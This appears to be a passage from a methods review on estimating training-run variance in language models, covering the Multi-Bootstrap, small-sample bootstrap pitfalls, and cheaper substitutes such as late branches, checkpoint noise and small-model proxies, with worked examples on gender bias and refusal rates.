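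Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, used both methods. They trained models without the examples for a particular skill, such as responding to check in chess, and then measured how much data the models needed to learn it later. They repeated this second stage from many checkpoints of each model, so their main analysis includes 312 experiments from only 27 original runs. Because they treat the original run as the unit of replication, adding more experiments from the same 27 models would not make their conclusions look much more certain than 27 runs can justify.

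### The Multi-Bootstrap

All these calculations need a formula for the standard error, and some measures of bias have no simple one. The *bootstrap* avoids this by treating the observed data as a stand-in for the whole population and drawing new samples from it. Sellam and colleagues designed a version for experiments with several training runs and a limited test, which they call the Multi-Bootstrap. For $n_s$ runs and $n_x$ items, it works as follows:

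1. Draw $n_s$ runs at random from the observed runs, with replacement. Some runs will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw $n_x$ items from the test in the same way.
3. Score each drawn run on the drawn items and average over the runs.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, for example 1,000.

When the measure is an average of item scores $\ell$, such as accuracy, each repetition produces

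$$\hat\theta^*=\frac{\sum_{r,i}u_r\,v_i\,\ell_{ri}}{n_s\,n_x},$$

where $\ell_{ri}$ is the score of run $r$ on item $i$, and $u_r$ and $v_i$ are the numbers of times that the repetition drew that run and that item. The middle 95 percent of these values is a common choice of interval for the recipe's mean.

Suppose three runs answer four questions. Run A gets questions 1, 2 and 4 right, run B gets 1 and 4, and run C gets all four, so the average accuracy is 75 percent. One repetition might draw runs A, C and C and questions 1, 3, 3 and 4. Run A then scores 50 percent and both copies of run C score 100, for an average of 83 percent. All the drawn runs must answer the same drawn questions, so that an easy set raises every score together.

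Drawing individual answers from the whole table would break this structure. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that this underestimates the variance, and recommends drawing rows and columns separately. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that no bootstrap can be exactly right for such data, but that drawing rows and columns separately usually overestimates the variance only slightly.

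Sellam and colleagues distinguish two designs for comparing recipes. In a *paired* design, each baseline model has a counterpart that started from the same pretraining run, for example the same model after some extra training. The method draws one set of runs and one set of items, uses them for both recipes, and subtracts one average from the other. In an *unpaired* design, the two recipes' runs are unconnected, so the method draws them separately but still uses the same items for both. The share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign serves as a one-sided p-value.

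Pairing helps because a run effect that both models share cancels out. If three baseline models have bias scores of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20 and their counterparts have 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05, the two sets overlap heavily, yet each counterpart scores 0.15 to 0.20 lower than its baseline.

If each pretrained model has several fine-tuned versions, the method averages over those versions and draws only pretraining runs. When the baseline is a single model, such as the original BERT, Sellam and colleagues recommend estimating the distribution for the other recipe and reporting where the baseline falls in it. This comparison can't show how much the baseline would have changed if someone had trained it again.

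### Gender bias in 25 runs of BERT

Sellam and colleagues used the method to test a way to reduce gender bias. They measured bias with Winogender, a set of 720 sentences about 60 occupations in which a model must work out whether a pronoun refers to the person with the occupation. As in D'Amour and colleagues' tests, the bias score is the correlation across occupations between a model's gender associations and the actual gender balance. To get a score for each of the 25 MultiBERTs, Sellam and colleagues trained five small classifiers on the model's internal representations.

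Accuracy was similar across the pretraining seeds, at 62.6 percent with a variation of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. For the treatment, the researchers trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped pronouns such as "he" and "she". The treated models' correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. A researcher who compared an untreated model from one seed with a treated model from another could therefore have concluded that the treatment increased bias.

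The paired Multi-Bootstrap gives a much clearer result. The average correlation fell by 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261 ($p=0.001$). Accuracy fell by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance ($p=0.210$).

To test whether it would be better to use the swapped text from the start, they then pretrained another 25 models on it and compared them with the models that had seen it only in the extra 50,000 steps. The two groups came from different pretraining runs, so the comparison was unpaired. The models trained on swapped text from the start had a lower average correlation (0.192 compared with 0.256), but the p-value depended on what the bootstrap resampled.

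| What the bootstrap resamples | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds and occupations | −0.064 | 0.132 |
| Seeds only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |

Each row supports a different claim. Resampling only the seeds supports a claim about new runs tested on the same 60 occupations, and the evidence for a reduction there is strong. Resampling only the occupations supports a claim about these 50 models. A claim that the full treatment reduces bias about occupations in general, in any future run, requires resampling both, and the evidence for that claim is weak. However, a p-value of 0.132 is compatible with a useful reduction, so it doesn't show that the full treatment has no additional benefit.

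If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, the p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 from the seeds, 0.041 from the occupations and 0.057 from both. The occupations are the larger source of uncertainty, so adding occupations to the test would have helped more than pretraining more models, and been far cheaper. With three runs instead of 25, the seeds would probably have been the larger source.

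### The bootstrap with few runs

The mathematical guarantee behind the Multi-Bootstrap applies when there are many runs and many test items. Most tests have hundreds of items, but few studies have more than five runs, and a small set of runs poorly represents all the runs a recipe could produce.

Bootstrap intervals from a few runs are too narrow. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) explains that the bootstrap shrinks the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{(n-1)/n}$, which is 0.82 for three runs and 0.98 for 25. The simple bootstrap interval also lacks the larger multiplier that the t-distribution gives for small samples. With five runs and a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% margin is about ±3.1 points from the bootstrap and ±5.0 from the t-distribution.

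With three runs, a bootstrap that resamples only the runs gives a 95 percent interval that stretches from the lowest score to the highest. This is because all three draws pick the lowest run with probability $1/27\approx3.7$ percent, and the highest with the same probability, which is more than the 2.5 percent that the interval leaves out at either end. For the three Greek runs, the bootstrap interval would be 68.7 to 76.4, while the t interval is 62.9 to 84.7. Three independent runs all fall on the same side of the recipe's median a quarter of the time, so such a bootstrap interval misses the median in about one experiment out of four.

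A paired comparison can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a treatment changes the bias scores of three models by −0.25, −0.15 and −0.05. Every resample of these runs has a negative average, so the p-value is zero if the items stay fixed. But if the treatment had no real effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all three would still fall one time in eight. The 95% t interval for the average change includes zero, running from −0.40 to 0.10.

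*How Many Random Seeds?* recommended against bootstrap tests with fewer than 20 runs of each algorithm. Colas and colleagues later raised the minimum to 50 after finding that these tests report far too many false differences in small samples. By that standard, even 25 MultiBERTs are too few. The paired result for gender bias probably still holds, because its p-value of 0.001 is low enough to tolerate considerable error in the test, whereas a value just below 0.05 would not be. With three to ten runs, a t interval on one score per run, or on one difference per pair, is a better choice as long as the runs don't form clusters. This interval treats the items as fixed, so a claim about new items must also account for variation between items.

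## Cheaper substitutes for repeating a whole run

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters each. Each run used 256 A100 processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 processor-hours, so all ten took about 153,000. Running all 13 benchmarks on one checkpoint took about 28 processor-hours, less than 0.2 percent of the processor time needed to train the model.

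Cutting the number of test questions therefore saves little, and it makes runs look more different than they are. When Madaan and colleagues scored their models on a published selection of 100 HellaSwag questions instead of all 10,042, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points. This tenfold increase is almost exactly what we would expect if runs differed independently from question to question.

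Researchers can save far more by repeating only part of the training, or by repeating all of it with a smaller model.

| Substitute | What varies | What stays the same | Extra training per repeat, compared with a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare late checkpoints | The last updates of one run | The run | None |
| Branch at 90 percent | Text or order in the last tenth | Initial weights and the first 90 percent | 10% |
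| Restart from halfway | Random choices in the second half | Initial weights and the first half | 50% |
| Reinitialize some layers | Starting weights of those layers | Pretrained weights of the other layers | Depends on the retraining |
| Repeat post-training | Post-training seed | Base model | About 4% at 1B parameters |
| Repeat the whole run at 150M parameters | All the random choices | The recipe, apart from settings that depend on size | About 2% of a 1B run |

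The 4 percent figure comes from the computing times in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* and includes testing. The 2 percent figure holds if the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed. Compute then grows with the square of the model's size, so a model 15 percent as large needs about 2 percent of the compute ($0.15^2\approx0.02$).

### Branching near the end of training

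Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested whether a model learns faster if each training document starts with the address of its source website. They ran each experiment once. A standard run of their 1.6-billion-parameter model took 1,536 H100 GPU-hours and averaged 55.7 percent on ten tasks. A run with the web addresses averaged 56.7 percent.

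To estimate how much of this gain could be chance, Gao and colleagues went back to the standard run's checkpoint at 90 percent and trained the last tenth three times, each time on a separate set of text. The three models scored 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, a standard deviation of 0.1. The researchers concluded that the variance of their experiments should be low.

Part of this stability comes from averaging over ten tasks. On single tasks, the standard deviation was as high as 0.9 points. If the tasks had varied independently, the standard deviation of their average would have been about 0.16 points.

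The three models also had little opportunity to diverge. Gao and colleagues' recipe lowers the learning rate during training, and by the branching point it had fallen to about 12 percent of its peak. The three models scored 46.0, 46.2 and 45.8 on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. But the original run's score on the same questions had risen from 44.2 to 46.6 between 80 and 90 percent of the way through training, and all three branches inherited the changes made up to that point.

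A simple model shows what such a test leaves out. Suppose a finished model's score is

$$y=\mu+h+b,$$

where $\mu$ is the recipe's mean, $h$ is the effect of everything before the branching point and $b$ is the effect of what comes after. If the two effects are independent, full runs have a variance of $\sigma_h^2+\sigma_b^2$. Branches from one checkpoint have the same $h$, so their variance is only $\sigma_b^2$. With $\sigma_h=2$ points and $\sigma_b=0.5$, full runs would have a standard deviation of 2.06, while branches would have one of 0.5, however many of them a researcher trained.

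Branches can still improve an estimate of $\mu$ if they come from several full runs. With $T$ runs and $B$ endings for each, the variance of the overall average is

$$\frac{\sigma_h^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{TB}.$$

When runs branch 90 percent of the way through training, adding a second ending to each run is a better use of a fixed budget than adding more full runs only if $\sigma_b$ is more than about 0.47 times $\sigma_h$.

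Gao and colleagues' main conclusion probably holds, but their separate training runs are better evidence for it than the branches, because they include the variation in early training that the branches lack. The team repeated the comparison at three other model sizes and on two other corpora, and the web addresses raised the average score in all six settings, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. If the addresses had no effect, six gains out of six would happen by chance one time in 64.

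The results for single tasks are less reliable. On Social IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, the change ranged from −1.6 to +2.4 points across the six settings, although the branches' standard deviation was only 0.6. Some of that range could reflect real differences between settings, but anyone who used the branches to estimate the noise would have trusted the result from any one setting too much.

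### Earlier restarts and new layers

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint takes more compute, but it lets more of the training vary and can show how late in training a behavior can still change. In one of Feng and colleagues' RL runs, for example, continuations from the halfway point ranged from rarely admitting failure to usually admitting it. Wide disagreement among the continuations is strong evidence that the recipe is unstable, but agreement could mean only that the training they shared had already settled the result.

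Giving some layers new random weights, as Zhao and colleagues did with 80 copies of Qwen2.5, can also reveal that runs split into clusters. This method could understate or overstate how much full runs differ. The untouched layers keep what the original run learned, which makes the copies more alike than full runs. But the procedure also destroys part of a working model, and the copies may differ in how well they recover, which is a source of variation that ordinary runs don't have.

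### Fluctuation between late checkpoints

The substitute that takes the least compute needs no new training, only saved checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues measured noise by dividing the standard deviation of a model's scores at its last few checkpoints by their average. A score that averages 40 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points therefore has 2 percent noise.

They then checked this measure against their twenty 1-billion-parameter runs, which took about 23,000 GPU-hours in total. Across benchmarks, the noise between late checkpoints correlated with the variation between runs. The $R^2$ was 0.82 for runs with different initial weights and 0.86 for runs with different data orders, where 1 would mean an exact linear relationship.

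This is good evidence that late checkpoints can identify the noisier benchmarks, which is what Heineman and colleagues wanted to do. But the two kinds of variation could still differ in size. If the spread between runs were always three times the fluctuation between checkpoints, $R^2$ would be exactly 1, yet a researcher who used the fluctuation as an error bar would get one a third of the right size.

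Some of the correlation may also come from differences between benchmarks. A short test gives noisy scores both between checkpoints and between runs. Dividing the noise by the average score also raises both kinds of relative noise on a benchmark where every model scores only 2 percent. In the late checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the noise ranged from 0.4 percent of the score on PIQA to 54 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Across this range, the correlation can be high even if the substitute is wrong by a factor of two for any one benchmark.

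A few checkpoints are not enough even to measure the fluctuation. For OLMo 2 7B, Heineman and colleagues estimated the noise from smaller samples of 30 late checkpoints and compared the results with the estimate from all 30. On ARC Challenge, estimates from five checkpoints were within 20 percent of the full estimate only 44 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for 20 checkpoints. The 98 percent figure overstates how reliable 20 checkpoints are, because they made up most of the 30.

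This substitute could fail badly for a disposition. Suppose one run's refusal rate stays between 39 and 41 percent over its last 20 checkpoints and another's stays between 59 and 61. Someone who looked at only one of the runs would see a spread of at most 2 points and miss the 20-point gap between them.

### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Someone who wants to compare ways of fine-tuning one base model doesn't need to repeat the pretraining. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* shows why it is worth repeating the fine-tuning before comparing recipes. The researchers fine-tuned several large models to reason in Greek. Accuracy did not improve, and for several weeks they treated this as a data problem and built five more corpora. Then they retrained one version of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with new seeds. The scores spanned 7.7 points, more than any difference they had found between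 corpora or recipes.

The researchers tried keeping only the training examples whose written reasoning showed signs of real problem-solving, such as noticing and correcting a mistake. They predicted that models trained on the 15,607 best examples would score more than 2 points higher than models trained on the same number of random ones. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and training on all 62,562 examples also gave 69.5. Differences this small are not evidence that the selection helped, but single runs can't rule out an effect of a few points.

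The one accuracy effect that survived, a 6.9-point drop after a second phase of training on ordinary instructions, was also smaller than the 7.7-point range. But this estimate came from 15 separately trained models ($p=0.0008$), and averaging over runs makes a difference of that size much easier to detect. The 7.7-point range is a reason for caution when comparing two single runs, but effects averaged over many runs don't have to exceed it. The researchers measured the range for only one recipe and one family of models, so applying it to the others is an assumption.

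The low-scoring run was worse mainly at logic, not at everything. The logic score fell from 56.2 with the first seed to 35.6 with the second. Because the overall score is the average of mathematics, common sense and logic, that drop alone lowered it by 6.9 points, nearly the whole difference between the two runs. The project traces these swings in logic to a model's tendency to favor certain answers, so they largely reflect a change in that tendency rather than in ability. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that a model labeled "true" from 84.7 to 17.3 percent, because the model had shifted toward answering "unknown".

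All of these runs started from the same pretrained model, so they leave out any variation that pretraining would add. This omission is serious for refusals, because Chang and colleagues found that models sharing a base agreed much more closely than models from different pretraining runs.

### Repeating whole runs at a smaller size

A small model allows a researcher to vary every random choice, at the risk that a larger model would behave differently. *DataDecide* measured this risk for choosing training data. For every pair of its 25 corpora, it checked whether the corpus that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. *Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs for which the answer is yes:

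$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat y_A-\hat y_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the set of 300 pairs, $\hat y$ is a small model's score, and $y$ is the average score of three large models with different seeds. The term in brackets is 1 when the small and large models put a pair in the same order and 0 otherwise. Guessing would give 50 percent. Models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80 percent of the pairs correctly on the average of ten multiple-choice tests. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

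The figure depends heavily on the test. Heineman and colleagues calculated it for the same two sizes, once from the usual scores and once from the probability a model gives to the text of the correct answer.

| Test | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, probability of the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| MMLU | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA | 73.3 | 72.7 |
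| Social IQA | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| BoolQ | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 76.7 |

On BoolQ and GSM8K, the small models' usual scores predicted which large model would do better no more reliably than a coin flip. The probabilities that small models give to correct answers help because they can rise before a model starts getting answers right. For mathematics, though, *DataDecide* found that these probabilities predicted which large model would give correct answers a higher probability, but not which would solve more problems.

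Variation between runs causes some of the wrong rankings. If two corpora truly differ by 1 point and runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing a single run of each gives the right order with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)\approx76$ percent, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging three runs of each would raise this to about 89 percent. More small runs can't help when the corpus that is better at 150 million parameters is truly worse at 1 billion. *DataDecide* notes that such reversals are hard to tell apart from noise.

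Stopping runs early also saves compute, and *DataDecide* does this with the extra seeds at its smaller model sizes. Results from Madaan and colleagues give this some support, since the spread between their runs stayed fairly constant as scores rose. On ARC Challenge, the standard deviation was 0.80 points averaged over all checkpoints and 0.87 at the end. It was less constant on HumanEval, a coding test, at 1.11 averaged over all checkpoints and 1.75 at the end.

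### From average scores to dispositions

*DataDecide* and the study by Heineman and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so we can't assume a decision accuracy of 80 percent for refusals or biases. There is reason to expect a lower figure, because Chang and colleagues found that comparing one model from each of two corpora gave the wrong order for refusal rates 23 percent of the time, even when the models were the same size. Using smaller models to predict that order would add more errors.

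*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* compares social bias across the 25 corpora in *DataDecide* using only the default seed of each 1-billion-parameter model, so the differences between corpora include whatever chance contributed to each run. *DataDecide* already has two more complete public runs per corpus at that size. Measuring bias in those runs too would improve the comparison and require no further training.

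For an assistant's dispositions, repeating both pretraining and post-training with a small model seems the most promising substitute. It is the only one in the table that varies everything. Chang and colleagues also found that a new pretraining run changed refusals by similar amounts at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. It doesn't work for behavior that small models don't show. Late branches are risky because models that behave alike after one stage can differ after the next, as Lu and colleagues' copies did when DPO followed SFT.

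A few small runs can also help researchers use late branches to estimate how much full runs of a large model would vary. Suppose that at 150 million parameters, refusal rate has a standard deviation of 6 points across full runs and 2 points across late branches. If late branches of a larger model also have a standard deviation of 2 points, then 6 points is a better guess than 2 for its full runs. This assumes that the ratio between the two standard deviations stays the same as models grow, which a researcher could partly check by measuring it at two small sizes first.
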